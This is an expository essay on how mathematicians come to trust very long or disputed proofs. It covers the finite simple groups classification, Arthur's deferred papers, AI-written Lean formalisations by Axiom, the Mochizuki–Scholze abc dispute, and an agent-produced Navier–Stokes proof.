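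Mathematicians began to use the theorem at once. Within a few years they showed, for example, that if a group of rearrangements of a finite set can carry any six objects to any six positions, it must contain all the rearrangements or all the even ones. Every known proof of this relies on the classification. In December 1985 Scientific American's *The Enormous Theorem* presented the classification to the public as a theorem with a 15,000-page proof. Ten years later *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (Solomon, 1995) still described it as the combined result of work published mostly between 1955 and 1983. Nobody had yet published a proof for the quasithin groups.

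The classification is the base of a proof tower, a body of results in which later proofs use earlier theorems without reproving them. While the gap remained open, every result in the tower that used the classification was proved only on the condition that the quasithin case would turn out as expected. Mathematicians often state such a condition when they assume a famous conjecture, but here most readers had no way of knowing that there was one.

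Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a two-volume work of well over 1,000 pages. They found no new simple group, so the results that depended on the classification survived. As with Wiles's proof, specialists had thought a true theorem was proved before it was, but this gap had stayed open far longer.

### A second proof before the experts retire

By the early 1980s Gorenstein was planning a rewrite of the whole proof, and he began this second-generation proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon. They wanted to correct mistakes in the old papers, use later ideas and make clear how the parts fit together. In 1994 they expected the new version to take 3,000 to 4,000 pages. By 2018 eight of about eleven planned volumes had appeared, with Gorenstein still listed as an author although he died in 1992. The new proof assumes a list of background results, so the volumes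 do not contain the whole argument, and they have their own errata page. Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon also wrote a 350-page overview, which Scientific American likened to CliffsNotes study guides.

The rewriting matters partly because some of the proof was never written down. Aschbacher mentioned "well-known" theorems that weren't on paper, presumably because everyone working on the project knew them. Gorenstein warned in 1983 that the proof could become "lost to the living world of mathematics". In 2015, Smith gave the same reason for the rewriting: "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget." Steingart calls this danger "uninvention", a term from a study of how countries might lose the ability to build nuclear weapons.

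The ability to correct the proof could be lost when the people who wrote it die, even though the printed pages would survive. The proof depends on that ability because group theorists have always accepted that it contains what they call local errors, which a specialist can fix with known techniques. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if the experts in a field could correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics. Whether a proof is fixable therefore depends on who is alive and what they remember, so the same pages could be fixable in 1985 but not in 2045. The distinction between local and other errors is also vague, and a sceptic could call it a way of playing mistakes down. The quasithin case was certainly not a local error, since settling it took so much new mathematics.

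Understanding and verification are hard to separate for a proof like this. If understanding consists of abilities, as Avigad holds, then losing it would also leave future readers less able to verify the result. A formal proof avoids this problem because a proof assistant's kernel can recheck it even after everyone who understood it has died.

### Can a group know what no member knows?

Nobody has read the whole proof of the classification. Whether anyone knows it depends on the kind of knowledge, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish three. People can know that the theorem is true by taking the specialists' word for it, just as readers of a physics announcement can know that the Higgs boson exists. Knowing the proof itself requires understanding its overall structure and key steps and being able to carry out most of those steps. Someone who knows the theorem from the proof has worked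 through the argument, as its author or as a careful reader, and believes the theorem for that reason.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that no individual knows the proof in the demanding sense, or knows the theorem from it, but that the community of group theorists may know both. They compare this to saying that NASA knows how to build a space shuttle. One engineer can design the software and a chemist can make the fuel, and between them the staff know everything the job requires. Habgood-Coote calls this fragmented knowledge in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, and adds that the whole answer must be available for the group to act on. For the classification, someone has to understand each part, and some people have to know how the parts connect. This does not require a collective mind, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell deny that group theorists are organised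 enough to count as an agent with intentions of its own.

Habgood-Coote and Tanswell extend the idea to surveyability. If a proof must be surveyable by a single person, the classification has no proof. Its defenders can drop the requirement, as Teller did for the four colour theorem, or they can let a community meet it jointly, with different people going through different parts. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell recommend the joint version and think it describes what mathematicians already do. Anyone who rejects both options has to deny that the theorem has been proved, and they consider Buzzard's doubts about the classification a reasonable step toward that denial. Buzzard had complained that, thirty years after the announcement, the proof available to a non-expert still relied on papers citing others that never appeared.

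The quasithin gap shows a weakness in the collective account. A community whose knowledge is divided among its members can easily fail to notice that a piece is missing. In 1981 a group theorist could have understood his own part of the proof and believed in good faith that somebody else had dealt with the quasithin groups, and nothing in his own part could have shown him that he was wrong. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell accept that nobody could have known around 1980 that the proof was free of serious errors, however good their reasons for thinking so, and they date the community's knowledge of the proof to 2004. Even this assumes that all the contributors understood their own parts, and it may require counting people who had died by then as members of the community.

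The account also depends on people having written the parts. When a program produces a proof of similar size, no one at first understands any part of it. The community would have to learn the parts before it could know the proof in this sense, even if a checker had already established that the theorem was true.

### Five hundred papers with a 1% chance of error

A simple calculation shows why so long a proof might worry people. Suppose that it consists of 500 papers, that it needs every one of them, and that each has a 1% chance of containing a fatal error, one that breaks the argument as printed. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 500 papers are sound is

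0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7%. On average, five of the papers would contain a fatal error. With 300 papers, the low end of Gorenstein's estimate, the probability is still only about 5%. For 500 papers to have a 95% chance of all being sound, the risk in each would have to be about 1 in 10,000, and it is hard to believe that refereeing achieves this when some referees cannot follow the papers.

Mathematicians are far more confident in the classification than that, partly because most errors can be repaired. An argument can fail even though its conclusion is true, and specialists can often find another route with methods they already have. If they could repair 99 out of every 100 fatal errors, the risk of an irreparable one would fall from 1% to 0.01% per paper, and 500 papers would have about a 95% chance of containing none. Nobody has measured the real repair rate. Feit wrote in 1983 that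 most experts expected any remaining errors to be minor oversights or correctable by the classification's own methods, and expected none to lead to a new simple group.

The assumption of independence is wrong too. The papers have authors, techniques and lemmas in common, so mistakes in them are likely to occur together. If the average risk stays at 1% per paper, this correlation makes it more likely that there are no mistakes. In the extreme case, where either all 500 papers are sound or all contain mistakes, the chance that they are all sound is 99%. But if several authors share a misconception, they are unlikely to catch it in each other's work, and it could affect many papers at once.

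The theorem also has support that does not depend on any one chain of papers. Gorenstein argued in 1982 that so many people had studied simple groups from so many points of view that any important possibility would have come up repeatedly. Aschbacher and Smith in a sense tested this argument when they worked through an entire class of groups and the list of simple groups stayed the same. The second-generation proof covers much of the rest again, though some of the people who produced the first proof also worked on this one.

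According to a story Solomon told in 1982, a colleague asked Thompson to imagine that St Peter would let him into heaven only if he found the one group missing from the list. Thompson thought he would have no chance. If he was right, the fact that nobody has found a missing group is weaker evidence than it seems that the list is complete. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell make a related point using the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's work on when people can infer from a lack of news that nothing has happened. The inference is good only if somebody reliable is looking and would report what they found. A new sporadic group would certainly make news, but an error in an old paper might not, because mathematicians who suspect one usually just write to the author.

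The 0.7% figure is thus a poor estimate of the chance that the theorem is true, but it does show that very little confidence in the theorem can come from assuming that referees found every mistake.

### Arthur's unwritten papers

The classification is unusually large, but other important work also cites papers that do not exist. Buzzard raised the problem in 2019 in Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong*, though he thought there was only a small chance that any of mathematics' "great castles" stood on sand. James Arthur's 2013 book on the endoscopic classification presents one of the largest recent theories.

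Its subject is automorphic representations. Very roughly, these are the basic vibrations of spaces built from groups of matrices, as sine waves are the basic vibrations of a string. Number theorists study them because they carry information about equations in whole numbers. Arthur classified the automorphic representations of symplectic and orthogonal groups by relating them to those of the group of all invertible matrices, and Mok later extended the work to unitary groups. The main tool is the trace formula, which equates a sum over representations with a sum of integrals over the group. To compare two groups, Arthur had to match their integrals.

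In the book, Arthur deferred several proofs to four papers he had not yet written, numbered A24 to A27 in the bibliography. Colette Mœglin and Jean-Loup Waldspurger later proved what A24 was meant to contain. *Local Intertwining Relations and Co-tempered A-packets of Classical Groups* (Atobe, Gan and colleagues, 2024) proves the results promised for the other three, which were still missing. The paper is over 200 pages long and also justifies some technical facts that Arthur and Mok had used without citing a source.

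Arthur had suggested how to prove some of the missing results, but when Atobe and colleagues tried his suggestions they ran into very difficult calculations, so they developed a different method. They also had to avoid circular reasoning, because Arthur's proof is an induction on the size of the group, and the proof for one group may use the classification only for smaller groups. Several useful published results also relied on the classification for larger groups, so Atobe and colleagues proved them again without that assumption.

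They still had to assume one result, the twisted weighted fundamental lemma. A fundamental lemma states that certain combinations of integrals for one group equal matching combinations for related groups. In the weighted version, each integral includes an extra factor that keeps parts of the trace formula from being infinite. The twisted version also involves a symmetry of the group, such as the one that sends a matrix to the transpose of its inverse. Ngô Bảo Châu had proved the unweighted lemma. Pierre-Henri Chaudouard and Gérard Laumon had proved a weighted version for split groups, which are the simplest kind. Specialists expected the same method to work in the remaining cases, but in 2024 nobody had published the argument.

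In November 2026, Halleck-Dubé (2026), in *The Weighted Fundamental Lemma for Non-Split Groups*, claimed to have proved the missing cases and so made Arthur's classification unconditional. He points out that the gap mattered even to people interested only in split groups, because many inductive arguments pass through non-split groups. Until specialists have checked his preprint, which is nearly 200 pages long, anyone who uses Arthur's classification is relying on either an assumption or a very new proof.

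Many results already rely on Arthur's work. Atobe and colleagues list applications including work on the Gan–Gross–Prasad conjecture and the counting of automorphic representations. These results were conditional for more than ten years, but this was less troubling than the use of the classification of finite simple groups before 2004, because Arthur's bibliography showed which papers were missing. A careful reader could find the condition, and other mathematicians knew what they had to prove.

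### Axiom's formal proofs

A proof assistant does not accept a citation to an unwritten paper, and Lean lists a `sorry` left in its place among the proof's axioms. Formalising a proof therefore tends to expose missing parts. In August 2026 a Lean project on Feit and Thompson's theorem filled in its last `sorry`, a case of the Brauer–Suzuki theorem. The textbooks the project followed all cited this case without proving it. To prove it, the project had to build an entire branch of group theory from scratch.

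That theorem is only one component of the classification. In November 2024, Lean users were still proposing warm-up exercises online for the full result, such as proving that all the groups on the list are simple (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). In autumn 2026, the start-up Axiom announced that its AI system had produced a formal proof of the whole classification. The proof uses Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code.

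If the proof passes the tests for machine-written code, nobody will have to rely on the old referees. The hardest of the four questions about such a proof is then whether the formal statement is right. Buzzard reports on Xena that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, in more than 900 files. About 5,600 of these lines affect the theorem's meaning because they contain the definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. By comparison, a reader of Gonthier's four colour theorem has to check about 230 lines.

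Buzzard thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the formal definition of one sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. Each of the 26 sporadic groups needs its own entry, so a successful proof is good evidence that every entry is right, provided that each entry describes exactly one group.

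The argument breaks down if an entry is too broad. A definition that accidentally let in several groups would make the theorem weaker but still provable, like Fermat's Last Theorem restricted to exponents that are multiples of 4. An entry that admitted every finite simple group would make the theorem trivial. The warm-up exercise from 2024 would catch an entry that let in non-simple groups, but not one that let in extra simple groups, so somebody has to read the definitions. Reading 5,600 lines is a substantial job, but far smaller than refereeing 10,000 pages, and people need to do it only once.

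In November 2026 Axiom also announced a formalisation of the Stacks Project, an open-source reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,100 per page. The agents worked in parallel within a loose hierarchy and found many of their tasks on their own. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom described algebraic geometry as a "huge black hole" in formalised mathematics, which left researchers with little to build on when they wanted to check new work in the field.

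The classification has one main statement for people to examine, whereas the Stacks Project has thousands of definitions and theorems, and future proofs may use any of them. A wrong definition will often make a later theorem impossible to prove, which offers some protection. That protection is weaker if the agents that wrote the definition also wrote the formal version of the later theorem, since both could depart from the original in the same way. Carina Hong, Axiom's chief executive, told Mehta that the definitions should not "fight with each other", but definitions can agree with each other and still differ from the ones mathematicians use. The Stacks Project already exists in ordinary prose, so a reader who doubts a formal definition can compare it with the page it came from.

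## The disputed proof of the abc conjecture and the computer check of Scholze's theorem

Checking a formal definition against its source only works if mathematicians agree on what the source means. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers that he said proved the abc conjecture, a central problem in number theory, and experts still disagree about what happens at one step. The papers run to about 600 pages, far fewer than the classification of finite simple groups, but they introduce so many new concepts that most number theorists cannot read them. Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn, one of Mochizuki's critics, had doubts about a dense proof of his own and asked Lean users to check it. They verified it, and two of the project's leaders later joined an attempt to do the same for Mochizuki's theory.

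### The abc conjecture

David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé independently proposed the abc conjecture in 1985. It concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The quantity rad(abc) is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 16 + 21 = 37, the primes are 2, 3, 7 and 37, so rad(abc) = 1,554, which is much larger than c. The sum 3 + 125 = 128 is unusual because c is larger than rad(abc). Since 125 = 5³ and 128 = 2⁷, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so rad(abc) = 30.

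The conjecture states that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy

c > rad(abc)^(1 + ε)

The conjecture would be false with ε = 0. The triples 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ give infinitely many cases where c is larger than rad(abc), because 8 always divides 9ⁿ − 1 and rad(abc) includes the factor 2 only once.

In Scientific American's *Proof Claimed for Deep Connection between Prime Numbers*, the number theorist Dorian Goldfeld says that a proof would solve many famous problems at once, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat's theorem requires a version with an explicit bound. Suppose that c is always less than rad(abc)², as it is in every known triple. If aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, the primes dividing aⁿ, bⁿ and cⁿ are the same as those dividing a, b and c, so their product is at most abc, which is less than c³. The bound then gives cⁿ < c⁶, so n is at most 5, and mathematicians had proved the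 theorem for exponents 3, 4 and 5 by 1825.

### Two number systems that share multiplication

Mochizuki calls his theory inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. It grew out of anabelian geometry, which tries to recover a geometric object from a group of symmetries attached to it. One aim of the third paper, *Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory III*, is to construct "splitting monoids of logarithmic Gaussian procession monoids" by "multiradial algorithms". Mochizuki explains in the introduction that such an algorithm makes sense from the point of view of an "alien arithmetic holomorphic structure", which is the number system of one "Hodge theater" as seen from another, across an arrow of the "log-theta-lattice". A reader has to learn all of these terms to understand that explanation, and many of the definitions depend on earlier work. Mochizuki has listed 17 other papers that someone would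 have to formalise as groundwork for the four IUT papers.

In *On the Formalization of IUT*, Mochizuki (2026) gives a simplified model of the central idea. He takes two copies of the whole numbers and matches each nonzero x in the second copy with xᴺ in the first. The two copies then share their multiplication. For N = 3, for example, 2 × 3 = 6 becomes 8 × 27 = 216, which is 6³. They do not share their addition, because 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 8 + 27 = 35, whereas 5³ is 125.

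The matching also stretches sizes. If one measures x by its height, h = log |x|, then xᴺ has height N·h. Mochizuki wants an algorithm that starts from what the copies share and reconstructs enough of the addition in both, with only a small uncertainty e. One could then compare the two heights within a single number system. If the comparison showed that they agree up to e, it would follow that

N·h ≤ h + e, and so h ≤ e/(N − 1)

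A quantity that barely changes when multiplied by N cannot be large. Mochizuki concedes that finding such an algorithm looks hopeless at first, particularly for the whole numbers. He says that IUT provides one for elliptic curves, which are defined by certain cubic equations. In the theory, h is the height of such a curve, and the algorithm's output is called the "multiradial representation".

The fourth paper, *Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory IV*, turns the resulting bound into a general inequality for points on curves. For a triple of whole numbers, this inequality becomes log c ≤ (1 + ε) log rad(abc) plus a constant, which is the abc conjecture in logarithmic form.

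Even number theorists who knew the surrounding field could not judge whether the algorithm worked. According to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020), a report on phys.org, many of them assumed that the proof was sound and that they only needed to catch up, because Mochizuki had a reputation for careful work. Workshops in 2015 and 2016 did not produce a general understanding, though several participants reported progress at a workshop in Kyoto where Mochizuki presented the theory in person. According to Motherboard's *mathematicians closer to understanding epic 400 page proof*, he had written that every researcher in arithmetic geometry was a "complete novice" in his theory and so not qualified to give a definitive judgment on it. Most dense theories are opaque to outsiders at first, as Thurston's geometry was, but Mochizuki's claim also meant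 that experience in the field could not count as grounds for doubting him.

### The objection to Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Scholze and Jakob Stix, of Goethe University Frankfurt, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. Scholze and Stix concluded that the proof failed at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. There, Mochizuki uses Theorem 3.11, which describes the multiradial representation, to deduce the inequality that bounds the height.

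The theory contains many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix simplified it by identifying the copies with each other, then followed the argument through. The theory measures sizes on several copies of the number line, and the proof has to carry values from one line to another. They found that a value carried around a loop of these lines comes back multiplied by a factor other than 1. Consistency then requires a correction that grows like the square of ℓ, a prime number used in the construction. In the simplified model, this correction makes the uncertainty e at least (N − 1)·h, so the inequality N·h ≤ h + e is true for every h and does not limit h.

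Mochizuki replied that their simplification had created the problem. He accepts that the loop is inconsistent if one works within a single number system, but he says his proof depends on keeping the copies distinct. *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, his long defence of the papers, is built around what he calls "logical AND relations", which roughly means that the shared data must play one role in one number system and, at the same time, a different role in the other. His *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) also has a section on the identification of copies.

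Keeping copies apart can matter. One can make a sphere from two copies of the complex plane by gluing each nonzero z in one copy to 1/z in the other. Someone who first identified the two planes would be gluing 2 to 1/2 in the same plane, and would not get a sphere. Scholze complains that when he and Stix asked what goes wrong in IUT if all the copies of a certain symmetry group become one, Mochizuki could not name any relationship that held before the identification and failed after it.

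The two sides therefore disagree about more than a calculation. Mochizuki thinks his critics have replaced his theory with a cruder one, while Scholze thinks the extra copies serve no mathematical purpose. Scholze said in a 2020 comment that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". A reader quotes the comment under *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, a post on the blog of Peter Woit of Columbia University.

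### Publication and Joshi's version

*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the papers in February 2020 and published them in 2021. Mochizuki is its editor-in-chief, but the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision. Masaki Kashiwara, who led the team that examined the work, told reporters that its many new notions had made it hard to understand. His colleague Akio Tamagawa praised a "totally new, innovative theory". The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs* reports these remarks and Scholze's response that his view had not changed.

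Two well-known specialists had publicly named the step they thought was wrong, and the journal's acceptance did not give other mathematicians an argument they could follow for that step. Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie* reports that most of the field still regards the conjecture as open and that few experts are now willing to discuss the matter. Benjamin Collas, a French mathematician at Kyoto who finds many of the theory's concepts useful, is organising an international research year in 2027 and 2028 to bring specialists together on the wider subject.

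Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona took a middle position, arguing that Scholze and Stix were right that the published proof was incomplete, but that Mochizuki was right to distinguish the copies. He set out to define the differences between the copies precisely, using more widely known mathematics, and then claimed a proof of the abc conjecture on that basis. The Donut (2024), a newsletter, describes his attempt to fix the proof as a new controversy. Mochizuki rejected Joshi's work as a misunderstanding of IUT, and Scholze did not accept that it proved the disputed inequality. Their rejections do not show that Joshi is wrong.

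### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

Scholze knew from his own work how hard it can be to judge a dense proof. He and Dustin Clausen had been developing condensed mathematics, a new foundation for topology that lets mathematicians apply the methods of algebra to objects with a notion of limit. To include the real numbers, they needed a theorem about liquid vector spaces. Scholze spent much of 2019 on the proof and thought the result might be his most important so far, but he was not certain it was correct. The argument was too complicated for him to hold in mind all at once, and as far as he knew, nobody else had worked through the details. On 5 December 2020, he posted a challenge on Buzzard's blog, Xena, to check the theorem in a proof assistant. The resulting project was called the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

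The theorem concerns two numbers with 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, a profinite set S and a p-Banach space V. It states that

Extⁱ(ℳₚ′(S), V) = 0 for every i ≥ 1

A profinite set S is a limit of finite sets, such as the set of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and ℳₚ′(S) is a certain space of measures on S. A p-Banach space is a complete vector space in which multiplying a vector by t multiplies its size by |t|ᵖ. The Ext groups describe obstructions to certain algebraic constructions, and by the theorem no such obstructions arise.

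The difficulty arises when p is below 1. If p = 1/2, for example, one can define the size of a vector (x, y) as √|x| + √|y|. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have size 1, but the point halfway between them, (1/2, 1/2), has size √2, or about 1.41. The set of vectors of size at most 1 therefore curves inwards and is not convex, but much of the usual theory depends on convexity. Clausen and Scholze avoided this problem by replacing the real numbers with a system of infinite series with whole-number coefficients. Each series represents a real number roughly as a decimal expansion does. Scholze had a proof that used this replacement, but he did not understand why the replacement was needed.

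Johan Commelin led the formalisation. He and his collaborators worked from a blueprint, a detailed written version of the proof divided into small lemmas, each linked to its counterpart in Lean. Scholze answered their questions and supplied further details. By the end of May 2021 they had checked the argument's central technical result, the part Scholze had worried about. Science Focus, a magazine from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that the proof was correct apart from a few slight imprecisions and that Commelin did the vast majority of the work up to that point.

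The part of the proof that worried Scholze took about six months to formalise. The rest took more than a year and was completed on 14 July 2022, with Adam Topaz among the main contributors. Most of this work was on standard background that specialists took for granted, including the theory of Ext groups, which Lean's library did not yet cover in the necessary form. Gonthier had a similar experience with the four colour theorem, where the controversial calculations were the easiest part to formalise.

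Scholze said that the project taught him what makes the proof work. To formalise the core of the argument, the team had to prove Gordan's lemma, a standard result about whole-number solutions of linear inequalities. The lemma states that for a finite list of inequalities such as y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 2x, a finite set of solutions generates all the others by addition. In this example, (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) are enough. When Scholze saw how much convex geometry the team needed, he realised that the replacement of the real numbers turns a non-convex problem about them into a convex problem about the integers. The proof works mainly because of this reduction, and he asked other mathematicians whether anyone had used it before.

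Before the project, Scholze could justify the steps but could not fully explain why the central one was there. Afterwards he could, and he also had an idea to look for in other problems. This counts as a gain in understanding on both Avigad's account and the rival account based on explanation, although the evidence is Scholze's own report.

Lean also helped in a more modest way, by displaying at each point what remained to be proved and which facts were available. Commelin told Scholze that he could formalise the core while seeing only a step or two ahead, without keeping the whole structure in his head. Commelin also found a simple explicit construction to replace one whose existence depends on difficult results from another field, so the formal proof needs less background than the original.

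All of these gains came from people deciding what to define, which lemmas they needed and whether an easier route existed, and from an author who followed their progress, rather than from the kernel's check of the proof. If a program had written the same code overnight, Scholze could have stopped worrying about correctness, but he would still have had to study the code to find the role of convexity.

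### Two attempts to formalise Mochizuki's theory

Commelin and Topaz are now core members of Project LANA (Lean for Anabelian Geometry), which aims to build a Lean library for anabelian geometry and to find out whether IUT is correct, without taking a side in advance. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) announced the project on 31 March 2026. Preparations had begun in autumn 2023. Fumiharu Kato leads the project, and the other core members are Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist in San Diego, and Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's in Kyoto.

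The Project LANA team has not reached a verdict. According to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), which summarises the interim report the team released on 17 July, many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11. The difficulty involves the q-pilot, which stands in for the unmultiplied height h in the simplified model. One can calculate its size directly, in the number system where it was defined, or through the data that the multiradial algorithm reconstructs. Mochizuki treats the two calculations as "tautologically equivalent", but the team could not find a clear explanation of why in his papers. Project LANA's *LANA Project Report July 2026* (2026) identifies this as a specific compatibility problem and records that the team has not reconstructed a proof of it. The team doesn't know whether the gap is in the mathematics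 or in its own understanding.

The report supports each side on a different point. Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, concludes that LANA has found a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, and that the journal therefore published an incomplete proof. In a comment on that post, Wolfgang Keller objects, quoting the report at length, that LANA disagrees with Scholze and Stix about what the problem is. LANA agrees with them that the loop of number lines is inconsistent and that repairing it would make the inequality useless. But on LANA's reading, Mochizuki compares sizes on only one side of the link between the number systems, so his argument does not need to go round the loop. LANA calls the compatibility he needs "not manifestly false".

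Woit, who called his own view a non-expert one, replied that this changes little because Mochizuki has still not given anyone a convincing argument for the step. Woit seems right on the practical question, since other mathematicians cannot treat the abc conjecture as a theorem while a team that spent more than a year on the proof cannot supply a necessary step. But LANA's analysis counts against the stronger claim that nothing like Mochizuki's strategy could succeed. If the team has understood Mochizuki correctly, Scholze and Stix's diagram does not refute the strategy, and someone might still prove the missing compatibility.

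Mochizuki has a separate Lean project with Hoshi and others. In his April 2026 progress report, he writes that he values Lean more for communicating his theory than for verifying it, since he considers its logic simple. He describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study his papers without some confidence that they are correct, but cannot gain that confidence without studying them. He argues that accusations and social standing have no effect on precise, machine-checked code, so such code could break the circle.

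He divides the work into five stages. The first is the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, and in April the group was still in an early part of it. The group had skeletal code for the last part of the stage, which deduces the corollary from an intermediate statement called "Theorem 3.11.5" that does not appear in the original papers. Mochizuki said the code was not yet detailed enough to release.

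Such a skeleton could be valid and still leave the dispute unresolved. Lean would accept that if N·h ≤ h + e and N > 1, then h ≤ e/(N − 1), but this does not establish that N·h ≤ h + e for any elliptic curve. Mochizuki's code treats parts of the theory as black boxes with stated properties. If those properties include the compatibility that LANA cannot prove, the code checks a conditional statement that assumes the disputed point. Mochizuki accepts that the first stage mainly directs attention to the second, the proof of Theorem 3.11 itself.

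Lean was useful to Scholze because he and Commelin's team agreed on what each object was, and the team could ask him about any unclear point. Project LANA includes two of the same people, uses the same software, and talks to Mochizuki. But it cannot enter the argument for the compatibility into Lean until someone states one, and Mochizuki regards the two calculations as obviously equivalent. The project intends to put the remaining points into a form that can be translated into Lean. If it succeeds, or if Mochizuki releases complete code, his critics will have a definite statement to examine. Even if the code passes Lean's check, they would still have to agree that its definitions describe the objects in the 2012 papers before they could conclude that Mochizuki had proved the conjecture there. A complete formal proof of the abc conjecture would not need that agreement, because the conjecture's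 formal statement mentions only whole numbers and their prime factors.

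## The machine-written Navier–Stokes proof

A formal proof can establish a theorem without showing that the paper published with it is correct. This became a practical problem on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI systems had written both the 166-page paper and the Lean code. The code soon convinced mathematicians that the theorem was true, but they took about seven weeks to work out the paper's main ideas. By then a group led from Cambridge had found that the code and the paper prove some of the steps differently.

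### A smooth force and an infinite speed

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid that fills space continuously. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate the motion in a small region. The viscosity term νΔu spreads the motion out. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that as much fluid enters any region as leaves it.

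Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier–Stokes equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. It might instead blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so the equations would no longer describe a real fluid if a blowup occurred.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. It accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, A in unbounded space and B for a flow that repeats periodically. Statements C and D are that for some smooth starting motion and some smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever. OpenAI claims a proof of C and D in its announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*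 (2026). This leaves A open, since smooth solutions could break down under a carefully chosen force but always last forever without one.

*Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) restates the main theorem. For every viscosity ν > 0, there is a smooth force, zero outside a bounded region of space and time, for which a solution starting from rest stays smooth until time t = 1, when its speed becomes infinite. The fluid's energy stays finite throughout.

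The force makes the problem easier to approach. One can choose almost any velocity and pressure, put them into the equations and solve for f:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

So it is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed, but f will normally become infinite too, which the Clay rules forbid. To avoid this, the terms on the right must grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f and all its derivatives stay finite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach, using what Scientific American calls an "often-overlooked piece" of the equations. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, quotes Córdoba's reaction to the announcement: "We're a little bit in shock."

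OpenAI's flow is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching as it gets thinner and faster. Its energy can stay finite because the fast region shrinks. For example, if a round region of width L moves at speed 1/L, its energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, or L³ × 1/L² = L, which goes to zero as the speed goes to infinity.

To prove statement C, the paper needs a uniqueness result as well as a flow that blows up, because another flow with the same start and force might otherwise stay smooth. One of the mismatches between the paper and the Lean code is in the proof of this uniqueness result.

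### Eighty-eight hours, then seventeen

The figures on how the proof was produced come from OpenAI. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, its researchers set an unreleased model to work on all the open problems. They ran many copies of the model as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. The researchers gave statements A and B to some groups of agents, and C and D to others.

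The researchers also gave the agents easier problems, including the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and found a blowup that needs no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex, an OpenAI coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

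The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

If a page of mathematics takes about 1,000 tokens, the agents wrote nearly 800,000 tokens for every token in the paper. Human authors discard a lot too, but they remember some of what failed and can tell a reader why they chose their approach. OpenAI's researchers had guided the search, but they credited the proof to the system, so readers of the proof had no human author to question as Commelin's team had questioned Scholze.

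### Belief before understanding

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result from the first day, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Two weeks later, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct, as reported in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

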